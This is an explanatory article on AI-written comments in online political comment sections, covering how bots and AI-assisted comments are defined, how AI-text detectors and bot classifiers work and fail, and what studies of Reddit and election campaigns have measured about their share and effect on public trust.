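# AI-generated text in online political comment sections and its effect on public trust

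## What counts as a bot, an AI-written comment and public trust

A comment section is the space beneath a news story, video or social media post where readers can write a public reply. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone with a browser has been able to use a language model, a program that generates text. A person or an organisation can now fill comment sections with fluent political opinion at almost no cost. This raises the questions of whether the make-up of political comment sections has changed, and whether any such change affects how far people trust the news media, the government, elections and one another.

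The number of AI-written comments may not predict their effect on public trust. If they are common but readers take them for human ones, they might sway opinions without changing trust. Trust might also fall when AI-written comments are rare, if people think they are everywhere, because people's estimates of how many bots they meet need not match the actual number.

### Where political comments appear and who reads them

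On Facebook and YouTube, comments appear below the post or video. On X, formerly Twitter, each reply is itself a post, which other users can share without the original. Reddit has thousands of topic forums, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. People go there mostly for the comments, which users vote up or down. Some newspapers keep a comment section at the end of each article, though many have closed or restricted theirs and left the discussion to social media.

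Researchers have studied comments on traditional news sites more than those on social media. Kubin, Merz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding news-related user comments and their effects*, reviewed 248 studies of comments on news. Of these, 179 looked only at comments on traditional news sites. Among the 65 that included social media, 52 covered Facebook, 10 YouTube and 6 Twitter, and none covered TikTok. The reviewers ran their search in April 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, so what was known by then about the effects of comments came very largely from studies of comments that people wrote.

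Far more people read comments than write them. Backholm, Fagerholm and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging in the digital public sphere*, surveyed 2,516 Swedish-speaking Finns in autumn 2024. About 61% said they read comments on news at least sometimes, while 8.4% said they wrote them that often and nearly 72% said they never wrote any. In the United States, Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, found that 86% of the adults they surveyed read social media comments at least sometimes, and more than half read them often.

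Donati and Song paid Facebook to show posts on racial justice to about 135,000 users, who left some 1,500 direct comments, or roughly one for every 90 people reached. This rate is probably higher than usual, because they had asked Facebook to pick out users likely to react, comment or share. The commenters were also unrepresentative of the audience. Even in areas where Republicans had won under 30% of the vote, about 55% of the comments were conservative. The posts were progressive, which may have given opponents more reason to write.

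Survey answers about "reading comments" describe a habit, though, and are a poor guide to what anyone sees on a given day. In a second campaign, Donati and Song reached about a million users with posts that either already had comments or had none. Facebook hides the comments on an advertisement until the user clicks, and only around 0.3% of users clicked to expand a post that had them. People presumably open more threads under posts they chose to follow than under advertisements, but a post can still reach hundreds of times more people than its comments do.

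If comments affect trust, they must do so mostly through readers who never post, and researchers cannot find these readers by collecting comments.

### Four things people call bots

News reports often run together two facts about a comment's text and two facts about the account that posted it.

An **AI-written comment** is one whose text a language model generated, whether a person or a program posted it. A retired teacher who asks a chatbot for a reply to a post about pensions and pastes in the answer unchanged has posted an AI-written comment, even though her account is genuine and no software runs it.

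An **AI-assisted comment** is one that a person drafted, edited or translated with a language model and then posted as their own. For example, a Polish speaker in Leeds might write her opinion of the council in Polish and post a model's English translation. The opinion is hers, though most of the English wording came from the model. The border with the first category is blurred because a model's help can range from correcting a comma to writing four paragraphs from a five-word prompt. Detectors, which are programs that score how likely a text is to have come from a language model, make errors, and even an accurate score doesn't show whose idea a comment was.

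An **automated account** is one that software operates. If it presents itself as a person, it is a social bot. Many automated accounts don't pretend to be people. Reddit's AutoModerator, for example, is a bot that posts no AI-written text. It replies to posts with reminders of a forum's rules, using text that the forum's human moderators wrote beforehand. Social Media Today reported that Reddit now marks permitted automation of this kind with an "[App]" label beside the username.

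An **inauthentic account** misrepresents who runs it, whether a person or software does the posting. A party worker who posts by hand under six invented names runs six inauthentic accounts, none of which are bots. Organising such posting to look like spontaneous support from many independent citizens is usually called astroturfing. *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a similar commercial practice, in which marketers plant posts and comments on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinion.

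One case can fall under several of these headings. In an experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from inauthentic accounts. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) describes the experiment as part of Reddit's "contentious history with AI".

A platform has to decide which of these things it objects to, and Reddit has chosen to target automated accounts. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts which look "fishy" would have to prove that a human runs them, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The company looks at signals such as how quickly an account tries to write. Using AI to write a comment does not break Reddit's rules, according to a TechCrunch report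 that Slashdot quoted in *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, though subreddit moderators may set their own rules. Huffman called the practice annoying but said the aim for now was to ensure "a real, live human behind the accounts you're seeing". Reddit could therefore remove every social bot on the site and still leave up AI-written comments posted by people, such as the retired teacher's.

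The share of internet traffic that comes from bots does not indicate how many of the commenters under a news story are bots. Traffic consists of requests to load pages and other data, so a search engine's crawler that visits a comment thread a thousand times adds a thousand requests and no comments. Traffic figures have nonetheless been used as evidence for the "dead internet theory", which began as a forum post in 2021 and holds roughly that bots have replaced people online. In an article on the theory, Fortune (2025) wrote that data from cybersecurity firms increasingly bore it out, citing Cloudflare's finding that bots made up nearly a third of internet traffic and Imperva's that nonhuman sources made up nearly half.

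### Share of comments, share of accounts, share of what readers see

Even when the categories are clearly defined, the AI share of a comment thread depends on what is counted. In a hypothetical thread of 200 comments from 150 accounts, language models run three of the accounts, and each of the three posts ten comments. AI then accounts for 15% of the comments (30 of 200) but 2% of the accounts (3 of 150), and a news report could correctly cite either figure.

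A third measure is the AI-written share of what readers see, which is the number of views of the 30 comments divided by the number of views of all comments in the thread. This share depends on ranking. Suppose the platform puts ten comments at the top and most readers stop there. If four of the ten come from the AI-run accounts, 40% of the comments those readers see are AI-written. If other users have voted all 30 comments down to the bottom, those readers see none of them. Only readers who scroll through the whole thread see the 15% share.

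If 20 of the 147 people in the thread each pasted in one comment from a chatbot, the share of AI-written comments would rise to 50 in 200, or 25%, but the share of AI-run accounts would stay at 2%.

Even without AI, a small share of users can write much of what appears in a comment section. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote about half of all the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. Politics was the most unequal of the six subject areas, and inequality rose sharply during presidential elections. The share of comments and the share of accounts are therefore likely to differ most in political threads. Heavy posting is also weak evidence that an account is a bot. Kim and Noh checked for users who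 repeated the same or similar text and found only a small group of them.

A platform's own statistics can count several different things. According to Engadget, Reddit announced in July 2026 that its automated systems were blocking 23 million views of spam, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and revoking close to two million fake votes each day. The number of views is about 900 times the number of posts and comments. The votes involve no text, but they help decide which comments a reader sees first, so a campaign can change how a thread looks without writing anything. Engadget and The Star both report that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in the first quarter of 2026, but Engadget compares it with the previous three months and The Star with the same period a year before. The number of removals can also rise without an increase in spam. Reddit attributed the growth in the spam it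 caught to better tools and said there had been no meaningful increase in spam overall.

The most useful measure for studying public trust is the AI-written share of the comments readers see, but outside researchers can seldom get it. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Facebook users respond to false news, covered 294,988 commenters but lacked the view counts needed to compare the people who commented on a post with those who saw it. Donati and Song knew their audience because they had paid to reach it as advertisers. Most measurements of AI-written text in comment sections are shares of comments or accounts, and it is usually unknown how closely these reflect what people read.

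### What researchers mean by trust

"Public trust" also has several meanings. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people, and five outcomes recur. The questions below are typical, but the exact wording varies by survey.

| Outcome | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Trust in news media | Do you agree that you can trust most news most of the time? |
| Trust in government | How often can you trust the national government to do what is right? |
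| Election confidence | How confident are you that officials counted the votes accurately across the country? |
| Satisfaction with democracy | On the whole, how satisfied are you with the way democracy works in your country? |
| Trust in other people | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful in dealing with them? |

The first two are forms of institutional trust, meaning confidence in bodies such as government, parliament, courts, election authorities and news media. Election confidence is the narrower belief that officials counted the votes fairly and that the result is legitimate. It can change within a week, since supporters of the losing side tend to report less of it once the result is known. Satisfaction with democracy concerns the political system rather than the current government, so someone who dislikes the cabinet and wants to vote it out may still be entirely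 satisfied with democracy. Trust in other people, which social scientists also call generalised or social trust, does not concern institutions.

A change in one of these does not imply a change in another, because people judge different things on different grounds. Measures of a single outcome can also diverge. In Ireland, the share of people who trust most news most of the time fell from 51% to 42% in a year, according to Waterford News & Star's *Trust in news declines in Ireland while avoidance hits record high*, which reported on the 2026 edition of an annual survey. Yet 71% still rated RTÉ News, the public broadcaster's service, as trustworthy. A researcher's conclusions about trust can therefore depend on whether the survey asks about news in general or a particular source.

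Comment sections make the problem worse because readers can blame a bad thread on many different people or institutions. A reader who finds abuse and suspected bots under an article on the budget might think less of the newspaper for hosting them, of the politicians under discussion, or of her fellow citizens. She might also think less of comment sections, which is not one of the five outcomes. Dobber and Hameleers (2025), in *The Social Media Comment Section as an Unruly Public Arena*, surveyed 906 people in the Netherlands in three waves and found that those who read more comments under news stories on social media later trusted the news media less. Finding out whether the same people also came to doubt the vote count or their neighbours would require separate survey questions.

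## How AI-written comments are detected

A comment rarely shows whether a person or a language model wrote it, so researchers who count AI-written comments usually have to infer this from the wording. They run a detector over thousands or millions of comments and calculate the share it flags. How close that share is to the true one depends on the detector's false positive rate (the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags) and its sensitivity (the share of AI-written texts it correctly flags).

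Most text detectors are either statistical detectors, which measure how predictable a text is to a language model, or trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Account-level detection is a separate task in which researchers use posting patterns and profile data to find accounts run by software.

### Statistical detectors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. After "the government should tax the", for example, it might give "rich" a probability of 40% and "yachts" 0.1%. Models mostly pick likely tokens, while people choose words for what they want to say and so write improbable ones more often.

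Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, turned this difference into a score, which their program calculates in three steps:

1. A language model processes the comment and gives the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total, called the log-probability, is a negative number that lies closer to zero the more predictable the comment is.
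2. At each position, the program draws other tokens that the model could have put there, leaving the preceding text as it was. It does this 10,000 times by default and calculates the log-probability of each set of alternatives.
3. The program subtracts the average log-probability of the alternatives from that of the comment, then divides by the alternatives' standard deviation, a measure of their spread.

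score = (log-probability of the comment − average for the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

If a comment has a log-probability of −110, and the alternatives average −140 with a standard deviation of 10, its score is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. The machine-written texts that Bao and colleagues tested typically scored about 3, while human-written texts scored around 0. Comparing a comment with alternatives is useful because some subjects lead to predictable wording no matter who writes about them.

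The scoring model can differ from the model that wrote the text, which is useful because researchers seldom know which model wrote it. When Bao and colleagues set the threshold so that Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stories, it detected 87% of those written by ChatGPT. Binoculars, another commonly used statistical detector, compares the predictions of two related models.

### Trained classifiers

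RoBERTa is a 2019 language model that researchers use to sort text rather than write it. To make a detector, they collect human-written texts, have other models write texts on the same subjects, and label each text by its origin. They then adjust RoBERTa's internal weights until its output matches the labels, and test it on texts left out of the training. GPTZero and Pangram, which companies sell as services, are also trained on labeled human and AI text.

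A classifier trained on suitable examples can use any regular difference between human-written and AI-written texts, and on social media there are many. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, wrote longer tweets than people did, with many more emojis and fewer links and mentions of other users. Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) assembled 472,097 human-written and AI-written texts in 22 languages from five platforms for *MultiSocial*, and trained detectors on them without difficulty, though it mattered which platform the training texts came from.

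Classifiers may do badly on text unlike their training examples. OpenAI trained a RoBERTa detector on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Bao and colleagues tested the detector on text from newer models and measured its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The smaller version of the detector averaged 0.75 on ChatGPT's text and 0.57 on GPT-4's. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no labelled examples, averaged 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's.

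Researchers who study political posts have used both kinds of detector. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of posts on X, followed a method based on a RoBERTa model trained on 8,000 election-related claims written by people and by three open models, Llama, Falcon and Mistral. None of these models powers ChatGPT, which many X users would have been more likely to use. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments, partly because existing classifiers had mostly been trained on news and essays and partly because running one on millions of comments would have been slow.

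### Why comments are hard to classify

Many comments are only a sentence or two long, which gives a detector little evidence. Statistical detectors often average a measurement over all the tokens in a text. An average over fewer tokens varies more by chance, so a fixed threshold wrongly flags more human-written texts when they are short. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) calculates that if a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts of 200 tokens, it should wrongly flag about 12% of those with 50 tokens, provided that the average score of human writing does not change with length.

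They then tested three real detectors. The table gives the results for Binoculars, the best of the three. The middle column uses one threshold for all lengths, chosen to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens. The right-hand column uses a separate threshold for each length to keep false positives near 5%.

| Length of text | False positive rate with one threshold | Sensitivity with a threshold for each length |
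|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 tokens | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 tokens | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 tokens | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Adjusting the detector's threshold for text length removes most false alarms, but the detector then misses most short AI-written texts. Janga and Zhan estimate that a simpler detector, which uses only the average log-probability, would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI-written texts. Their human-written texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and their AI-written ones from two small open models, so the exact percentages may not apply to political comments.

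Text length affects detectors differently. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting texts to 50 words lowered Fast-DetectGPT's sensitivity from 72% to 32%, but its false positive rate stayed at 1%, probably because its score already adjusts for the spread of the alternative wordings it compares. RADAR caught 74% of the AI-written texts when they were short, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the short human-written ones. Binoculars gave stable results at all lengths, contrary to what Janga and Zhan found. The effect of length evidently also depends on the texts and on how researchers set the detection threshold.

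Comments contain slang, spelling mistakes, emoticons and hashtags, which are rare in the news articles and essays that researchers have mostly used to develop detectors. Quotations cause a different problem. If someone pastes a well-known line from a constitution into a comment, a statistical detector may flag it because language models can predict the line very easily. Someone may also quote a chatbot's answer to mock it, so a comment posted by a person can contain AI-written text.

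A correct flag can mislead when a commenter has used AI to translate a comment, because the opinion may still be their own. Researchers have also found that several detectors wrongly flag English written by non-native speakers without AI. In other languages, detectors may miss most AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the detector Binoculars caught only 15% of AI-generated text that was not in English.

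The models people use to write comments keep changing. A detector's error rates are measured on particular models and prompts, and within a year many commenters may be using different ones.

### Recent tests on social media posts

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko tested detectors on posts about 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The human-written posts all dated from before March 2022. Half the posts in each test were AI-written, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote the AI posts from a short description of a topic and a stance, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar posts was 99.9% accurate. Detectors without that training were less accurate. OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector scored 38%, Binoculars with its standard threshold scored 57%, and GPTZero scored 94.5%.

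Dawkins and colleagues found that GPTZero's accuracy fell to 69% when GPT-4o paraphrased a real person's tweet instead of writing a new one. They also fine-tuned models on real tweets to imitate them, and the off-the-shelf detectors they tested then did little better than chance. When Llama models wrote posts from a topic description, Fast-DetectGPT was right 69% to 80% of the time, even though it could score the posts with the model that had written them. For GPT-4o's posts, it had to use other models for scoring, and its AUC was at most 0.71.

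A newer test, in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), gave similar results. On single posts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.68 and Binoculars had 0.67. A classifier trained on the study's own data reached 0.96, but only 0.72 on a dataset from elsewhere. A trained classifier's very high score therefore means little until someone has tested the classifier on posts from another source.

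Commercial detectors did much better in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts or on 200 texts by recent models, some of them in the style of Reddit posts. This is good evidence that they can recognise unedited output from a current model, but the sample is too small to show that false positives are negligible. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 200 human-written texts about one time in seven. If AI-written comments are rare, that rate is enough to badly distort a count of them.

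### From the flagged share to the true share

A detector flags some AI-written comments correctly and some human-written ones by mistake. The share it flags is the sum of the two:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides leaves:

flagged share − false positive rate = true share × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

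Dividing then gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If a detector flags 1% of human-written comments and 80% of AI-written ones, and it flags 2% of all comments on a news site, then the true share of AI-written comments is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 comments, about 127 are AI-written, and the detector catches about 101 of them. It also flags about 99 of the 9,873 human-written comments, so about half of its 200 flags are wrong.

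If the sensitivity is 40% instead, the same 2% flag rate implies a true share of about 2.6%, because the detector misses more AI-written comments. If the false positive rate is 2% rather than 1%, the estimate falls to zero, because human-written comments alone would produce that many flags.

The same uncertainty matters much less when AI-written comments are common. If a detector flags 30% of comments and catches 80% of the AI-written ones, the true share is about 37% if the false positive rate is 1%, and about 36% if it is 2%. Small percentages therefore need the most careful checking, and a news report that a few per cent of comments are AI-written means little unless it gives the detector's error rates.

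The correction also works only if both rates apply to the comments in question. Rates from long news articles are not suitable for one-line replies. In a study of 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, Visokay and colleagues allowed the false positive rate to vary with language, text length and type of website, and the sensitivity to vary with language. Their final estimates also accounted for uncertainty about these rates. For the years before ChatGPT, the share of pages their main detector flagged was well above their corrected estimate, although part of the gap came from differences between their sample and the web as a whole.

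Even a perfect correction applies only to the total. In the example with 200 flags, a moderator would know that about 99 were wrong but not which ones, so deleting all 200 comments would remove about 99 written by people.

### Thresholds, minimum lengths and old comments

Researchers can reduce false positives by setting a higher threshold, but they then miss more AI-written text. In tests by Bao and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT caught 98% of stories written by ChatGPT at a false positive rate of 10%, and 87% at a rate of 1%. A strict threshold is better when AI-written comments are rare. If the same rates held for 10,000 comments, of which 100 were AI-written, the looser threshold would catch 11 more of them but add about 890 false positives.

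Studies with strict thresholds often describe their results as conservative, meaning that the true share is probably higher. This is correct only if the AI-written comments the detector misses outnumber the human-written ones it wrongly flags. In the example where the true share was 1.3%, the detector overestimated it by flagging 2% of comments.

Excluding short texts also reduces errors, because detectors handle them worst. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) excluded texts under 70 tokens, the minimum Pangram accepts. They still treated their estimates for posts on X with caution, because Pangram works best on texts of more than 100 words. Visokay and colleagues required at least 500 characters. La Cava and colleagues combined a threshold of 0.99 with a minimum of 250 tokens, which excluded about three-quarters of the Reddit comments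 they collected.

When a study excludes short comments, its result describes only long ones and may overstate or understate the share of AI-written text among all comments. Chatbots tend to be wordy, so AI-written text may be more common among long comments than among all comments. But someone running many accounts could tell a model to write one-line replies, all of which the study would leave out.

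Comments posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a good way to measure a detector's false positive rate. Hardly anyone used a language model to write comments then, so nearly every flag is a mistake. Researchers can take these comments from the same site and the same kind of discussion as those they are studying, which makes them a closer match than any laboratory test. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on British and Swedish texts from before 2022, then measured its false positive rate on later texts that still predated ChatGPT.

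Such a check can also show which flags to count, since some detectors label texts "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT, and both rarely labeled them "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence flags as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Counting "mixed" labels also raised Pangram's rate substantially. Gueorguieva and colleagues counted both "AI" and "mixed" labels from Pangram as AI, which catches more AI-assisted text but probably also wrongly flags more human writing.

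Researchers cannot use old comments to measure how many AI-written comments a detector misses. To estimate that, they have to generate examples themselves and guess which models and prompts commenters use. The false positive rate can also change after 2022, as new topics come up or as people pick up phrases from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues allowed for this by letting the error rates in their calculation change after the early period.

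### Finding automated accounts

Account-level detection starts from behaviour rather than wording. In early studies of Twitter, according to the Social Science Research Council, researchers used simple rules to look for accounts that posted very often or whose posts closely resembled one another, though others in the field disputed these methods. Later programs used machine learning to combine information from an account's profile, activity, connections and the language of its posts. Some look for groups of accounts that act at the same time, which can reveal coordination even when each account looks ordinary.

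A count of bots cannot serve as a count of AI-written comments, because account-level methods and text detectors can classify the same comment differently. If a retired teacher pastes in a chatbot's reply, an account-level method should classify her as human, while a text detector may correctly flag her comment. If a program posts slogans written by campaign staff, an account-level method should flag the account, but a text detector may correctly classify the slogans as human-written.

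Research on detecting bot accounts has a longer history than research on detecting AI-written comments, but it has been troubled. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes a field with "widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions". Many of the problems start with labelling. Researchers need accounts that they know to be bots or people to train or test a detector, but they have disagreed about what a bot is. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is wholly or partly automated, while other researchers have given the label "human" to accounts that automatically post news headlines. If a detector uses one definition and its testers use another, some of its measured errors only reflect that difference.

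The known bots are also a poor sample of all bots. Operators usually run bots in groups whose accounts share quirks. A classifier can learn one group's quirks, score almost perfectly on other accounts in that group, and fail on a group that nobody has found yet. Some datasets are years out of date. Researchers can also inflate their results by comparing a new detector only with weak ones or by testing it on favourable data. Cresci and colleagues conclude that bot detection is far from solved, and that no single detector finds every kind of bot.

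Botometer is a program that scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation, and many researchers counted every account above some threshold as a bot. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil argue that these studies measured false positives and that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". They want readers to ignore any claim about the number or influence of social bots unless the researchers publish a list of the accounts so that others can check them by hand.

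Cresci and colleagues reply that Gallwitz and Kreil drew conclusions about a whole field from one detector, and tested it partly on the accounts of public figures, which are unlike most accounts. They also point to cases where platforms independently removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious. Two of Cresci's co-authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped develop Botometer and so have a stake in the dispute. The account removals show that researchers have found real bots, but not that the published percentages were right, since a detector can find many real bots and still wrongly flag many people as bots. The correction formula applies to accounts as well as comments.

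On what to do next, the two sides partly agree. Cresci and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- define the bots they are looking for and keep to that definition;
- have several people label accounts independently, using published criteria;
- use recent data, and test detectors on kinds of bots that were not in the training set;
- report how the results change with the threshold;
- check a sample of the results by hand, and share the accounts and their scores where privacy allows.

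Most of this would also improve studies of AI-written comments. Checking by hand would help less, because readers are poor at telling AI-written posts from human ones. Sharing data has also become harder, because X ended free access for researchers in 2023 and Reddit restricted access to its data.

Combining evidence from many posts may partly overcome the weakness of judging each post alone. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted AI-written messages in real streams of posts and tested several detectors, of which RoBERTa did best. He then grouped RoBERTa's scores by user, time and topic, which let him recover the planted campaigns. Random false positives should be scattered across a stream, whereas a campaign produces many flags on one subject within a short time. The method is suited to finding organised activity, but it would be much less useful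 for counting people who occasionally ask a chatbot to write a comment, because their posts need not form any pattern.

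## The measured share of AI-written political comments

The best available count for a large political forum comes from Reddit's r/politics, where a detector flagged 1.28% of long comments as AI-generated in September 2023, the highest month on record. There seems to be no comparable count of political comments for 2025 or 2026. Researchers have measured campaign posts, images, accounts and web pages for those years, and their results are easy to mistake for figures about comments.

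### Reddit from 2022 to 2024

La Cava and colleagues picked 51 of the 1,000 subreddits with the most subscribers by hand to represent five kinds of community. They put r/politics and r/changemyview among the five "discussion" subreddits and r/worldnews under "information seeking". They collected 38,074,021 comments from January 2022 to December 2024, leaving out empty posts.

They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, roughly 190 words, and ran Fast-DetectGPT on the remaining 9,032,003 with a threshold of 0.99. The table gives the highest monthly share of comments flagged as AI-written in each kind of community.

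| Kind of community | Subreddits | Highest monthly share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10 | 8.46% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support | 18 | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 13 | 6.33% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 5 | 3.13% | r/funny, May 2023 |
| Discussion | 5 | 1.28% | r/politics, September 2023 |

The highest measured monthly share of AI-written comments in any of the five discussion communities was 1.28%, in r/politics in September 2023, so each community's three-year average must be lower. The five together produced about 40,000 long comments a month, so the r/politics peak was probably a few hundred comments. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go to such forums to express their own views and have little reason to let a chatbot do it.

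The paper also lists 20.83% beside the discussion communities. This is their share of all the flagged comments, and the five categories add up to 100%. Quoting it as the AI share of political discussion would overstate the highest monthly figure about sixteen times. If these are shares of raw counts, they are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of discussion communities as the lowest adopters, since those communities supplied only 16% of the comments tested.

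The abstract's "up to 9%" is the peak for r/teenagers, and it is the least trustworthy of the peaks because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. One of the paper's tests required at least 50 flagged comments in a month, and r/teenagers met that threshold as early as April 2022. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these early comments, found them repetitive and unpunctuated, and attributed them to older text-generating tools. False positives seem at least as likely, since repetitive text is very predictable and a detector can mistake it for AI output. In most of the other communities, the flagged share began to rise only in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, so false positives were probably less of a problem there.

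### What the length filter and the threshold do to the figure

The length filter removed 29 million comments, or 76% of the total. It excluded much of what people write in political threads, including one-line insults, jokes, and two-sentence answers with a link.

If r/politics lost the same proportion of its comments as the whole sample did, and none of the excluded short comments were AI-written, the peak of 1.28% would shrink to about 0.3% of all comments that month. If AI-written text was equally common at every length, the peak would stay at 1.28%. If it was more common among short comments, the true share would be higher.

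La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative. They say that lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles it, though some of the extra flags are probably false positives.

The published shares are raw flag rates, uncorrected for the detector's errors. If the detector caught 40% of AI-written comments and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones, the r/politics peak would correspond to a true share of about 3%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the true share would be about 0.7%. A true share of 10% would mean the detector missed nearly nine in ten AI-written comments. That is unlikely if people mostly pasted in unedited ChatGPT text, but quite possible if someone was running a model trained to imitate Reddit users, since ready-made detectors do little better than chance on such text.

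### Changes over time, users and votes

Across the 51 communities, the flagged share rose fastest in the months after ChatGPT's release. It was fairly stable from September 2023, apart from a smaller rise in the first half of 2024. In r/politics, the share peaked fourteen months before the presidential election, rather than shortly before it as one might have expected.

Some of this levelling off may be due to the detector. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) also used Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments, and found that it reliably detected comments from only one language model, GPT-4o. If commenters switched to models that the detector misses more often, the measured share could stay flat while the true share grew. The same study scored 223,775 comments from 149 communities, and found that AI-written comments had not increased faster in communities where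 people ask for information than in comparison communities. On the main detector, they fell by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. This is evidence of where AI-written comments accumulated, but not of how many there were.

About 2% of active users posted all the comments that La Cava and colleagues flagged as AI-written. The detector flagged between 10% and 40% of these users' comments, and around 20% after the first wave of adoption. This could mean that a small group of people use a chatbot for some of their comments and write the rest themselves. The same pattern would appear if a language model ran the accounts entirely and the detector caught only a fifth of AI-written comments. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the detector's sensitivity on Reddit comments.

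Votes affect which comments readers see. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of flagged and unflagged comments in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month. They found no consistent difference in 76 cases. Flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26 and lower in one, r/worldnews in June 2023. The 25 cases include r/politics in August and October 2024, shortly before the election. In those two months, a flagged comment on r/politics scored higher than an unflagged one about 30 percentage points more often than it scored lower, on average.

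AI-written comments may therefore have made up a larger share of what r/politics readers saw in those two months than of the comments posted. But the comparison is rough, since it matched comments only by subreddit and month. Flagged comments in the discussion communities averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for the others, and long, informative comments may attract upvotes regardless of who writes them. The thread's topic and the commenter's popularity could also affect upvotes.

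An earlier study by Sun and others, cited by La Cava and colleagues, used a trained classifier on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that around 2.5% were AI-generated. That is broadly in line with the newer results, but it doesn't isolate political comments. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a before-and-after study of r/politics, labels the 30% of comments with the lowest scores for human authorship "LLM-assisted". The researchers chose that percentage, so it isn't an estimate of how many comments were written with AI.

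### Posts during election campaigns

The Reddit data cover the 2024 American election, but only long comments on one platform. Grimme studied the same election by applying his method for tracing campaigns to real social media posts. The method groups RoBERTa's scores by user, time and topic. He reports increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

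His result shows the direction of change and is compatible with almost any starting level. Grouping the scores reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Supporters often copy campaign messages during elections. If thousands of them paste the same message from a campaign's website and the classifier mistakes it for AI-written text, it would flag comments from many users on a single subject within a short time.

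Campaigns' own output is easier to study because researchers know who published it. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined American candidates' websites, emails and posts on X, and classified fewer than 10% of the items of each type as AI-generated. Their measure of the campaigns' AI use rose steadily from 2023 to 2025. Almost none of the AI-generated content was labeled. They found one website statement that some unspecified content was AI-made, and no disclosure on the 505 images from X that they had identified as AI-generated.

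Unlike most commenters, campaign staff must produce a lot of text to a deadline, which gives them a reason to use chatbots. However, their rate of use may not be an upper limit for comments.

An operator with a few hundred fake accounts could automate every word.

*Beyond speculation* (2025) used detectors to estimate the AI-generated share of social media texts, in many languages, that professional fact-checkers had examined. The share rose to 2.15% in 2024, with large differences between platforms and languages. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading or look harmful, so these texts are a poor sample of ordinary political posts, and they include few of the replies that make up a comment section.

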